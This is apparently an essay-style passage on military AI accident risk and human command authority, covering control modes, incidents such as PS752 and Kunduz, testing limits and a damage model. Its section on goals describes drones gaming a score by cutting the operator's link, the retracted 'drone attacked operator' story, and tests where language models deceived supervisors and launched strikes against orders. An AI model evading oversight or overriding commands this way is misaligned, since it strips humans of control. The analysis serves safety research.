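# Accident risk in military AI and the role of human command authority in limiting harm

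## What counts as a military AI accident and what command authority covers

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a drone's video, ranking possible targets or steering a missile. The software may be part of a weapon or run on computers in a headquarters, and in either place a failure can lead to an attack on the wrong people or the launch of a weapon without a valid order. Accident risk is the chance of such events together with the harm they do. The amount of harm depends partly on the machine and partly on command authority, the legal and practical power to permit, limit, stop or refuse a use of force.

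The problem predates modern machine learning. Air-defence systems that can track and fire on aircraft with little human help have been in service since the 1980s, and much of what is known about accidents comes from them. Many of these systems follow fixed rules instead of patterns learned from data. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that this difference matters less for operators than one might expect, because both kinds of automation make a system more complex to oversee.

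### Accidents, misuse and sabotage

An accident is harm, or a near miss, that nobody in the chain of command intended, whatever mix of software and human error caused it. Near misses include the nuclear false alarms, which ended without a shot. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), uses a narrower definition, which covers failures of autonomous weapons that harm people nobody meant to harm, or that cause harm at an unintended time or place. "Failure" is a broader term than "accident" and includes, for example, a drone that loses power and falls into the sea without harming anyone.

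An unintended engagement is an attack on a person, object or place that the commander did not mean to attack. In the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, the term also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the unit's orders and the commander's intent allow. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted, whether lawful or criminal, are not accidents because they follow from a decision.

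An unintended launch is the firing of a weapon without a valid order, or on an order based on false information. The second case counts as unintended because a leader who orders retaliation after a false radar warning means to fire but does not mean to attack first.

Accidents also exclude intentional harm. A commander who deliberately turns a system on a village has misused it, and so has an officer who fires in defiance of orders, even though that shot, like an accident, lacks a valid order. Sabotage is harm that an adversary intends, for instance by breaking into targeting software so that a battery fires on its own side. The Department of Defense groups hostile acts with accidental causes, listing hacking, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) among the causes of "failure", alongside coding errors and human error. That makes sense for a designer, who has to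 guard against all of them. Anyone estimating risk has reason to separate them, because tests can show how often a coding error appears but not how often an enemy will find and exploit it. Some cases are harder to classify. Jamming that cuts a drone's radio link is a hostile act, but if the drone then hits a bus that neither side wanted to hit, the harm counts as an accident.

A military AI system can cause an accident even when it runs exactly as its engineers built it. Its objective may be misaligned, meaning that the goal it pursues differs from what its commander wanted. UNIDIR gives the example of a machine that ends up denying an area to friendly forces as well as hostile ones.

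### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most common definition, which the Pentagon and UNIDIR both use in close variants, defines them by function, as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Phalanx gun on many warships, for example, has an automatic setting in which it detects an incoming missile by radar and fires without waiting for a sailor to agree.

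A decision-support system gathers information, proposes targets or recommends actions, while people make the decision. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project that, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in large volumes of battlefield data. Officers look at Maven's output, decide whether to strike, and send the order to a separate weapon.

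When the software in an autonomous weapon mistakes an airliner for a missile, the weapon can fire on it without a person's approval. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person has to accept it before anyone fires. How much protection that gives depends on what the person knows and how long they have to decide.

The boundary between the two is shifting. Loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, usually attack only with human approval, but *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes them as apparently able to attack without it. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande expect the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones to soon do so without an operator in the loop, and they want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software. In *The Pentagon's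 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) instead prefers to update the existing wording. UNIDIR warned in 2016 that a definition starting at launch might miss earlier failures in the software that advises on targets.

### Where people hold authority over force

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and describes targeting as a long cycle of decisions in which the release of a weapon comes late. In public debate, people tend to picture the decision as one person pressing a button.

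In NATO, the cycle starts with political authorisation from the North Atlantic Council, which is made up of the member states' representatives. The Council decides that an intervention is necessary, sets its objectives and approves broad sets of targets. Rules of engagement then set when, against whom and with how much force units may fire. Within those rules, the commander's staff analyse, vet and validate possible targets, nominate some of them and put these in a prioritised list. They then match each target to a suitable weapon. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Decision-support software therefore enters at a stage where most of the work gets done, before any weapon is launched.

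The commander next sets limits on area and time. Confining a weapon to a stretch of sea for an hour limits the damage it can do, even if it misidentifies everything it meets. Some forms of control then require a person to approve each attack. After approval, it can still be possible to abort the attack until shortly before impact. Review afterwards comes too late to help the people hit in the first strike, but it can prevent a second, which matters a good deal when many units run the same faulty software.

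Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, sort these decisions into strategic, operational and tactical levels. They also report wide agreement that human control should mean more than being able to call off an attack at the last moment. Beyond that, researchers disagree. Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, so adding autonomy at one point need not reduce control overall. Bode and Watts accept that the earlier stages matter but consider the interaction between operator and machine at the point of use decisive.

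Their different sources partly explain the disagreement. Ekelhof worked from doctrine, training courses and practitioners' accounts, which give much of their attention to planning. Bode and Watts examined shoot-downs of civilian and friendly aircraft, in which operators made bad decisions despite sound plans. Cases chosen because they ended badly will make the operator's decision look like the weak point. But planning can also fail to guide the use of force. Ekelhof quotes US Air Force doctrine on staffs so absorbed in daily detail that they lose sight of the commander's intent, which reduces execution to "blind target servicing".

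### Approval, supervisory and preset control

Under approval control, usually called "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack. Under supervisory control, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under preset control, usually called "human out of the loop", people set targets, area and duration beforehand and cannot intervene afterwards. This last phrase is a little misleading, because people exercise authority when they set those limits. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that weapons without direct human input can be lawful in many situations, provided that people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

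Commanders may have good reasons to give up the chance to intervene later. Radio contact with a submerged vehicle is difficult. UNIDIR adds that a commander may value radio silence, and the surprise it allows, above an operator's ability to watch a weapon and shut it down.

A weapon under preset control is not necessarily autonomous. The Pentagon classes a homing missile that locks on to its target only after launch as semi-autonomous, even though it may be impossible to recall, so long as an operator chose the target and procedure makes it likely that nothing else will come into the seeker's view. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper from the NATO air-power centre JAPCC, presents the three forms of control as stages through which a single system might pass, with approval control mandatory during testing and early fielding.

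Some weapons can switch from one form of control to another in seconds. The US Army's Patriot is an air-defence battery with a radar, several launchers and a crew in a control station. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, which is approval control. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which is supervisory control. In either mode the operator can still abort the missile in flight. If the crew left the battery in automatic mode and walked away, it would be under preset control, with no change to the hardware.

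If the crew does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception, and describe a trade-off between speed and human scrutiny. Speed matters because the crew has only part of a missile's flight time to respond, and the slides list flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. Hawley believes that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for direct human participation, but that automatic mode handles ambiguous situations badly against ordinary aircraft.

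A crew can also change the form of control without touching the mode switch. A battery in automatic mode cannot fire while its launchers are on standby. Ordering the launchers back to ready then amounts to ordering the battery to fire as soon as the system has a target, even if the person giving the order has forgotten which mode the battery is in.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Law, orders and manuals give a person formal authority, but that authority is effective only if the person can change what happens. Hawley reports that for roughly twenty years American air-defence systems operated under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that officials considered it met when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The earlier *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) sets a stricter test,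 under which supervision is effective when soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision on whether to fire, and do so without uncritically accepting the system's recommendation.

Effective authority requires information, time, competence and a working means of stopping the system. Bode and Watts set similar conditions for the operator, who must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, where it tends to go wrong, and the surrounding situation. The operator must also be able to question the system's output and abort.

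Lack of information is often the first limit on command authority. The operator may see a symbol labelled "missile" but not the radar returns behind the label. Training will not make up for this, because no amount of it can compensate for confusing displays, according to JAPCC's paper. Time sets a stricter limit. Once a fault starts, a person must recognise and stop it before the weapon does its damage. Otherwise, their authority over that attack is only nominal. After the 2003 war in Iraq, the US Air Force kept the right to approve every Patriot shot, but Hawley observes that there is often too little time to request approval when the target is a ballistic missile.

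Hawley is even more pessimistic about competence, arguing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that even good crews struggle to stay alert through long hours in which nothing happens. The means of stopping a weapon can also fail, however competent the crew. An abort command has to reach the weapon, so an adversary who jams the link takes away the operator's power to stop it, even though the operator's rank and orders are unchanged.

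Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, or to miss a problem the machine did not flag. It can lead an operator to approve a wrong attack even with the information and time to stop it. Experimenters have measured this bias in the laboratory.

A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that human control is sometimes impossible and sometimes an illusion that distracts from better safeguards, citing ship self-defence systems that must react faster than people can. The argument is hard to rebut for such weapons, and even Hawley, who wants better crews, concedes that reliable supervision of complex automation is in many respects unreasonable to expect. But command authority still matters because someone decides whether to switch the system on, in which waters, against what kinds of object and for how long. If nobody can intervene in the seconds that follow, those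 earlier decisions have to provide the protection people usually expect from an abort button.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether such authority limits harm is very uneven. Engineers can show how a fault would lead to an attack, but not how often this happens. Formal models give exact answers that are valid only to the extent that their assumptions are. The nuclear record consists of real emergencies with the highest stakes, but there were few of them and they involved old software. Official investigators of missile and gun accidents could question crews and examine equipment, though they often worked for the service whose conduct was at issue, and some of their reports remain classified. Reporting from current wars is the most up to date and the hardest to check.

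Experimenters can change one condition at a time and count the errors, usually with participants who are in no danger. Simulated crises let researchers observe whether AI models escalate or show restraint in wars that nobody could stage, though the decisions have no real consequences. Policies and audits record what commanders must do and whether their organisations complied, but compliance does not show how much harm was avoided.

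Secrecy affects nearly all of the evidence. Ekelhof notes that civilians have difficulty obtaining targeting material, and Bode and Watts, working from open sources, found more about what operators did in cases that went wrong than in ordinary service. An operator who rechecks a screen and holds fire may leave no public record, so outsiders probably know least about the cases where human authority worked.

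## How a software fault becomes an unintended attack

In a typical weapon system, a sensor takes a measurement, software turns it into a label such as "truck" or "missile", and a database adds what staff already know about the place. A display shows the result to an operator, and a radio link carries the order to the weapon. An early error looks like ordinary input to the next step, so a small fault can lead to an attack while every part of the system appears to be working.

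Engineers search for such faults by asking how each exchange between a person and a machine could go wrong. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends working through several general lists of failure types, because looking at an exchange from only one angle leaves the analyst's assumptions unchallenged. One of its questions is whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended. People can easily use highly autonomous systems for jobs they weren't designed for, which can lead to serious failures.

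### Sensors and classification

A sensor can work as designed and still mislead if its crew has set it up wrongly. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit had recently changed position, and its crew had not realigned the system with north, according to the Iranian report that Janes (2020) summarises. The system was off by 107 degrees. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) explains that the departing airliner therefore looked like a hostile aircraft or missile heading towards Tehran. The mistake was human, but a software error in the same calculation would have made the airliner appear to be on the same false course.

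A misaligned radar shows every aircraft in the wrong place, so anyone who compares its tracks with those of another radar can see the fault. The crew is less likely to notice it, because all the tracks on their own screen agree with one another. Canada, which lost many citizens, examined the case in *Command and Control Failures*, which argues that such a large error should have been obvious to the unit's superiors and that the unit needed their approval to fire. Iran's Air Defense Coordination Center had also cleared the flight to depart, so information that could have saved the aircraft was available outside the unit that fired.

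Classification can fail even when the sensor data are sound. The software learns from labelled examples, and it will learn any feature that separates them, including ones unrelated to the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to recognise 40 civilian vehicle models in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network's accuracy was 96.8 per cent on unseen images from those landscapes but fell to 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

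Shaya then blanked out the vehicles. A network given only the surroundings was still correct 75.6 per cent of the time in the familiar landscapes, but only 6.9 per cent in the new ones. When the surroundings were blanked out instead, accuracy in the new landscapes rose to 30.8 per cent. The surroundings had improved the network's accuracy in the familiar landscapes and reduced it in the new ones.

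Gaps in the training data can also do more harm once the rest of the data improve. In a further experiment, Shaya tested networks on images taken from a steeper or shallower angle than those in the training set. When no vehicle had training images at the new angle, and the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When most vehicles did have such images, accuracy for the few that lacked them dropped to 9.0 per cent, because the network classified most images of those few as one of the other vehicles. An army's image library probably holds many images of enemy tanks and few of local buses, so a network trained on it could classify a bus as a tank.

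These figures are not rates of wrongful attack, and picking one of 40 civilian models is harder than telling a tank from a bus. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on the easier task of finding any person or vehicle in new military footage from France and Norway. The best came close to 30 per cent average precision, a score that falls with both missed objects and false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. They conclude that developers still need military training data. Performance can drop even more sharply from one dataset to another. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that an infrared detector's overlap with the true targets (1 would be perfect) fell from 0.608 on one standard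 dataset to 0.001 on images of tiny ships taken from space. None of these systems was a fielded weapon, and armed forces may have better data than the public.

A wrong label looks the same as a right one on the operator's screen. An analyst may catch the error by going back to the original image or checking a second sensor, but after an autonomous weapon is launched, there may be nobody in a position to do so. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that an intelligence tool and a tool that nominates targets can make the same mistake, and that the consequences differ only because of how people use the output.

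### Databases and generated text

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The aircraft had a full crew and no AI in the modern sense, but several of its systems failed in ways that would matter just as much to an automated weapon. According to the American Society of International Law, the gunship had taken off early, before anyone had loaded the coordinates of protected sites into its targeting system.

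The crew had little to alert them that the hospital was missing from their map, because a map that omits a hospital looks the same as a map of a district that has none. The staff who keep the list of protected sites could have noticed that the aircraft had left without the list. After the investigation, the US military decided to load the coordinates of these sites before take-off, as Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016) reports.

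An outdated entry is especially hard to detect because every later step can work perfectly. If a database still lists a former barracks as military years after a school moved in, the weapon can hit the school at precisely the coordinates the commander approved. Only someone with recent images or local knowledge could tell that the label is wrong, and that person may have no part in the targeting process.

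Language models can also introduce false information, because they produce text by predicting likely words and sometimes include statements that no source supports. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists one such model, Scale AI's Defense Llama, among systems that developers have demonstrated for command, targeting and summarising reports. Suppose a model condenses twenty patrol reports and mentions a rocket launcher at a farm where no patrol saw one. The false sentence will read as fluently as the true ones around it. An analyst can catch the error by checking the original reports, but the summary is meant to save the analyst from reading them. If staff then file the summary and another program draws on it, the launcher appears in two documents, which makes it look confirmed.

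### Displays, modes and lost links

The Kunduz gunship's location system failed too. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a different orbit, which made the targeting less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates for a Taliban-held building, the system pointed to an open field about 300 metres away. Working from a verbal description, they chose the largest building near the field, which was the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the intended target, but the crew "remained fixated" on the hospital, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*.

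The display had given the crew two signs of trouble, first the empty field and later the jump to another building. A third came from a sensor operator who, according to the official account that Texas Public Radio (2016) quotes, warned that the target might be wrong and suggested a different structure. The attack went ahead anyway. Lists of who could detect a fault omit the risk that others will not heed the warning.

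Displays can also hide what a machine is about to do. A Patriot crew that forgets its battery is in automatic mode may get no sign of the mistake until the system fires, unless designers make the mode hard to overlook.

When a communications link fails, people receive only silence, which they can easily misread. The gunship's electronics had failed in flight, so its crew could not send or receive electronic messages. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a narrower view of the airspace. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly did not get through either, and an aircraft that sends no such signal looks like an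 enemy. People at either end of a link can notice that it is down if they expect regular messages. At least under approval control, a link that fails before the operator has approved an attack also prevents that attack.

### Abort and safety functions

Operators seldom use an abort command, so a fault in it may stay hidden until somebody needs the command. Test crews are best placed to find the fault beforehand. They can check fairly easily that the command arrives, but they have to fire a missile to check that it will turn away in time at full speed.

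A safety function can also cause danger even when it works. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The boats drifted without power, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel worked through the night to tow them in. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is a reasonable response to bad input on empty water, but less reasonable near other vessels. The problem is harder for aircraft, because a drone that breaks off its attack still has to come down somewhere.

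### Goals that defeat their purpose

In all the cases so far, some part of the system had wrong information or did not do its job. A misaligned objective can cause an unintended attack even when every part has correct information and works as designed. Developers cannot give software a commander's purpose directly, so they give it a measurable goal instead, and the software may pursue that goal in ways the commander never wanted.

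Suppose a drone earns ten points for each target it destroys, and its commander wants a road cleared of air defences before a convoy arrives. The area holds one well-hidden radar and a dozen parked lorries. The drone can earn far more points from the lorries, so it attacks them and returns with an excellent score, but the radar is still working when the convoy sets out.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. There are ten sites, and the human operator approves six strikes but refuses four, perhaps because civilians are nearby. A drone that complies scores 60. If the refusal is only a radio message, and nothing physically prevents the drone from firing, a drone that never receives refusals scores 100. The operator's authority therefore lowers the drone's score by 40 points. Designers might subtract 50 points for harming the operator. A drone that did so to prevent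 refusals would then score 50, less than it would by complying, but one that cut the radio link would still score 100.

Counting only approved strikes removes that incentive, because refused targets add nothing to the score. It also creates a new one, since a drone whose reports overstate its certainty about a target will get more approvals. A lock that keeps the weapon from firing without the operator's signal gives more protection than another penalty would, because it does not depend on the score.

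How realistic this is depends on the software. A program trained by trial and error repeats whatever raised its score in training, so it can learn to cut the link only if its training simulator includes a link that the drone can affect and the program happens to try cutting it. A plain image classifier could not learn to do this. The lorry problem needs only a badly chosen measure. The dashboard would show only success, but anyone comparing the score with the state of the road could notice the problem.

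A story about such a drone spread worldwide in 2023. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. The Society's summary, part of which Willison (2023) preserved, described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy missile sites while a human gave the final go-ahead. In this account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it treated the human's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. After the trainers penalised it for attacking the operator, it attacked the communication tower instead, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

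No such test took place. An Air Force spokesperson denied it on 2 June, and the Society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted having misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes the correction, which calls the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, but the story is not evidence of how often drones behave like this. Most retellings also overlooked that a drone that really needed a human's go-ahead to fire could not have fired at the operator without one. In the story, the human's "no" affected the drone's score, but nothing prevented the drone from firing anyway.

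*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises 2025 tests of 12 language models in simulated settings. The models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and in some cases launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. No weapons were attached, so the tests cannot show that a fielded system would do the same, but they make it hard to assume that an AI agent will stay within its orders merely because it understands them.

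### The drone boats off California

Two accidents during US Navy tests of small unmanned boats in the summer of 2025 show several of these faults acting together. The boats were part of a Pentagon effort to field large numbers of drones quickly. Reuters reported in August that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Its source was one person with direct knowledge, who asked for anonymity.

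On 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. A person on the dock mistakenly sent one drone a message that disabled the safety lock meant to keep it out of autonomy mode, and autonomy mode came on. The fullest account of the incident comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026).

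In that mode, the software's rules required the drone boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, but the nearest object was the boat towing it. The drone sped away while still tied on, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. It then turned back towards the captain at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. A rule meant to prevent collisions had helped to cause an accident, because whoever wrote it had presumably not considered a boat under tow. This is a modest real case of a written goal defeating its purpose without any intelligent scheming.

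The captain saw the fault at once but could not take control of the drone. Two other towboat captains limited the harm. One steered between the drone and the captain, who was in the water, and the other pulled the captain out about three minutes after the drone first moved. The drone boats carried no live ammunition because the programme's managers were not yet comfortable arming them. That decision may have mattered as much as the rescue.

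Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced it. Manson blames the person on the dock. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said that this person was not its employee. But the system also had a design fault, because one mistaken message could remove a safety lock. Developers addressed this by adding a physical button to block accidental commands and making the boats display their mode prominently.

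The second accident followed in July. One drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching at high speed and riding up on a wave. The people in charge knew that something was wrong with the first boat, but their attention was on repairing it as the second approached.

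UNIDIR uses "tight coupling" to describe systems with no slack between their parts, so that whatever happens in one part directly affects the next. It argues that in complex systems of this kind, trivial errors can grow into serious accidents before operators understand what is happening, even after careful design and training.

### What testing can and cannot cover

Testers can repair the faults they find, as the Navy's contractors did, but they cannot try every condition in which a weapon will be used. If ten factors affect a drone's performance, such as weather, terrain, viewing angle and jamming, and each can take five values, there are 9,765,625 combinations to test. Real battlefields have more variables, and the enemy has good reason to create the conditions that testers left out.

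Passing tests is also limited evidence of reliability. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred clean tests are therefore compatible with one failure in every hundred uses. This bound holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. A buyer who tested Shaya's network on the landscapes of its training data would have seen 96.8 per cent accuracy and might have bought the system.

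Repeated testing in one place can make a weapon less reliable elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. As its developers tune it to do well there, its performance may decline in the tropics, where nobody has tested it. War adds pressure to skip tests altogether. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider it plausible that time pressure and scarcity lead armed forces to deploy less controllable systems, but they think this depends on how much safety measures reduce speed or capability.

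The context for lethal force can also change while the weapon is on its way, which UNIDIR lists as a possible cause of failure. For example, a column of soldiers might be a lawful target when the commander approves the attack but surrender before the weapon arrives. No test before the war could have settled what the weapon should do then.

A flaw that testing misses is present in every copy of the software. Drones with the same software version will usually make the same mistake when they receive the same image, unlike gunners from the same school, who will make different mistakes. Buying from different suppliers helps less than a buyer might expect, because different networks can share a flaw. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and compared it with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X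 scored four to six points higher, so it relied on the background even more. The two scored almost the same on the complete images of the standard tests, so a buyer comparing those results would not have seen the difference. Because the copies are identical, a single correction can repair the whole fleet once somebody has found the fault. The harm done before then depends on how many copies are in use and how fast people can stop them.

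### How often these faults occur

Engineers can trace each of these faults from cause to effect, but they cannot say how often any of them leads to an unintended attack. Calculating a rate requires counts of both the failures and the occasions on which the system could have failed, and armed forces rarely publish either. When Reuters documented failures of Anduril's products, the company called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing the exact number of tests and how the company defined a failure.

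Even a known error rate would not be enough to predict the number of accidents, because that also depends on what the system encounters. During the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, American and allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, according to Defense Science Board figures cited by Brookings. A system that detected all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would still raise about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms. If the same system faced hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, almost none of its alarms would be false.

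Multiplying the chances of failure at each step gives the overall risk only if the failures are unrelated. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred uses would then fail together once in ten thousand. If a single cause can disable both, the combined risk may be close to one in a hundred. In Kunduz, the failures were partly related because the gunship's change of orbit degraded its targeting, and the crew then relied on a verbal description instead.

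Misaligned objectives are the hardest to quantify. Kempkey and colleagues roughly estimate how smaller wars might affect terrorism and conflict between great powers. They don't estimate the effect on loss of control over advanced AI, because they judge the mechanisms too speculative and expect that even rough figures would give false precision.

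## Models of how human authority changes the scale of harm

Engineering analysis can explain how a fault leads to one wrong attack, but the number of further attacks depends on how long the system runs before somebody stops it. Scharre (2016) built an argument on this point in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Scharre assumes that autonomous weapons would work properly most of the time and considers what happens when they don't.

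### Damage before people regain control

Scharre's model centers on damage potential, the damage a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it. This depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast the system attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how much time passes between failure and correction. The form of human control affects damage potential mainly by changing that delay. If a weapon needs approval for each attack, its operator has a chance to correct it after every one, while a weapon under preset control keeps attacking until its ammunition runs out or its mission ends.

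Scharre isolates the effect of control by comparing four anti-radar weapons and supposing that all four share a flaw that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen. It can hit at most one wrong object, and the operator can then stop firing more. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to encounter something it will misidentify. It also makes only one attack, but operators may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. A hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and asks for approval before each shot would be about as limited as the HARM. Without the approval step, the same drone could attack one wrong object after another until it ran out of missiles.

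A Harpy cannot return after launch, so nobody sends one on patrol, and launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If it is armed and can attack without human approval, its commander may have delegated to it the decision to start hostilities.

In Scharre's argument, human approval does not reliably prevent the first wrong attack, because operators may learn of a failure only after it has happened. He values operators because they can stop the attacks that would follow, as Patriot crews did in 2003. Autonomous weapons may fail less often than people, but a single flaw could do far more harm because identical copies share it.

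### A worked illustration

Scharre gives no equation, but the argument is easy to turn into one. The version below is only an illustration, with invented inputs, and it covers what happens once a fault has begun:

expected wrong attacks = (1 − c) × q × min(r × T, M)

Here r is the number of attacks per hour that the system proposes or makes, and T is the time to intervene, in hours. Their product, rT, is the number of attacks the system proposes or makes before anyone stops it. That number cannot exceed M, the number of weapons available, so the formula uses the smaller of rT and M. A share q of the attacks would hit the wrong target, and people who review the attacks one by one catch a share c of these errors. In every example below, the faulty system is wrong one time in five (q = 0.2) and has 100 weapons (M = 100).

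| Form of control | r | T | c | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approval | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Supervision | 60 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| No intervention for an hour | 60 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| No intervention for an hour, 50 units with the same flaw | 60 each | 1 | 0 | 600 |
| Hurried approval | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 15.2 |

Under careful approval, staff consider four proposals an hour, catch half the errors, and need two hours to realise that the system itself is faulty. By then they have seen eight proposals, of which on average 1.6 are wrong and staff approve 0.8 of those. Under supervision, nobody checks the attacks one by one, but the supervisor stops the system after a quarter of an hour. By then it has made 15 attacks, three of them wrong.

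Hurried approval leads to 15.2 wrong attacks, all approved by a person, which is worse than the result under supervision and even worse than an hour with no intervention. To match the supervisor, the hurried staff would have to catch 81 per cent of the errors instead of 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes conditions that could produce such a low figure. Reviewers may have to move too fast, lack access to the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over verification.

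The hurried staff also get no more warning than the careful staff. Reviewers catch an average of 0.8 errors in two hours in both cases, so a headquarters that counted only caught errors would see no difference. It would have to look at the share of proposals rejected, which is one in ten for the careful staff and one in a hundred for the hurried.

These results depend heavily on T, the time a crew takes to notice the fault. Fifteen minutes is plausible for a supervisor who can see what the weapons hit, but optimistic for one who sees only symbols on a screen. If the supervisor needed two hours, the system would use all 100 weapons and make 20 wrong attacks. If the hurried reviewers noticed the fault in 15 minutes, they would let through only 1.9 wrong attacks. Approval is therefore still safer when both crews notice the fault equally fast, but it adds little at a high pace, and most of the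 protection comes from being able to stop the whole system quickly.

Commanders can also limit harm by reducing M, which doesn't require anyone to monitor the system. A system sent out with ten weapons and no means of recall would make two wrong attacks on average, fewer than the supervised system with 100. This limit still holds if the radio link fails, but it also restricts the system when it is working properly.

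The figure of 600 is an average, so it does not show how the losses would be spread over time. Suppose each of the 50 units has a 1 per cent chance of developing the fault on any given day. Whether the units fail independently or all together, they make six wrong attacks a day on average. If they fail independently, at least one unit fails on about 40 per cent of days, and usually only one. If they share a flaw, no unit fails on 99 days in 100, and all 50 fail on the remaining day. An army that judged the weapon by its record would probably consider it safe until the first day that all 50 failed.

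### Two reviewers and one database

A second reviewer could raise c. If each reviewer catches half the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a quarter, and the careful crew's expected wrong attacks fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

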